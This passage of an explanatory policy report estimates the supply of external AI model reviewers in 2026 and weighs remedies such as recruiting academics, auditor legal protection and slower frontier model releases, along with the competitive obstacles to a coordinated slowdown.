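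Demand for reviews also grows while recruits are learning. If the number of reviews due doubles every year, it will be 1.7 times as high when recruits start their first review nine months after being hired. If it quadruples every year, it will be 2.8 times as high.

Newcomers can be useful before they finish training. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited technical work under an accredited auditor. They especially want to recruit academics, including doctoral students, who already have many of the skills and might welcome the extra income. If 100 academics each gave a tenth of the year, they would add 18,000 hours, nearly a quarter of the 2026 supply. Teaching a microbiologist to test models is probably quicker than teaching an engineer microbiology.

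Money may no longer be the main obstacle, at least for METR. In its list of updates, METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. At $400,000 per person-year, that would pay for about 178 person-years, though the money also has to cover research and other costs. METR had also hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes and moved some contractors into full-time jobs, but contractors who already worked on reviews add little to the total supply of reviewer-hours when they change jobs.

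Some qualified auditors may still refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where review matters most. Brundage and colleagues warn that a small audit firm could face a ruinous lawsuit if its honest findings caused a developer's share price to fall, so refusing might be rational. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, which could add reviewer-hours without training more auditors.

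### Releasing models less often

A slower release schedule is the only one of these remedies that requires no change from reviewers. Under the narrow rule, the 79,200 hours available in 2026 cover about 17 moderate reviews, or 3.4 for each of the five companies. Each company would have to wait 108 days between frontier models instead of 91. Keeping the load at 0.8, to leave some slack for queues, would lengthen the interval to 135 days.

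Faster scenarios require much longer delays. A company that built a new generation every 23 days would have to slow down nearly fivefold to reach 108 days. Under the middle rule, all eight developers would have to make their 2026 schedules 2.43 times as long. OpenAI and Anthropic, which advanced their frontiers about every two months, would then advance them about every five months.

Fewer releases would save less labour if each model were a bigger step. If companies released half as many models but kept developing at the same speed, each release would bring twice the improvement. If each review then took 25 per cent longer, the hours needed would fall by 37.5 per cent instead of 50. Company staff would also use unreleased models for longer before any outsider examined them. Companies would have to slow development to avoid both problems.

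Many people at the leading companies want at least the ability to slow development. In July 2026, 1,134 of their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Deseret News (2026) describes the letter as a demand to slow down until people can control the models, but it quotes a more cautious line, that society "may need the option to buy time", partly to strengthen oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

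The case for slowing down has become stronger since the Hugging Face attack. In September, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wants "time and breathing room" to fix such problems before companies build much more capable systems (Platformer, *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*). More time would also let new reviewers finish their training before the next large step in capability.

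The main objection to slowing down is that a company that does so alone loses ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about countries, saying that the United States can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause". According to Platformer, investors suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competitors, and they also see a threat to open-source AI. There is some reason for suspicion. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

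OpenAI showed that a company can pause by itself when it halted some of its model training after the Hugging Face attack, but a short pause doesn't necessarily help reviewers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 69 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, and the previous gap between releases was 64 days, so reviewers gained at most five days.

If rivals agreed to a longer slowdown, someone would have to check that they all kept to it. For an agreement between the United States and China, this could require AAL-4 audits, which would need many more skilled people than the model reviews they replaced.
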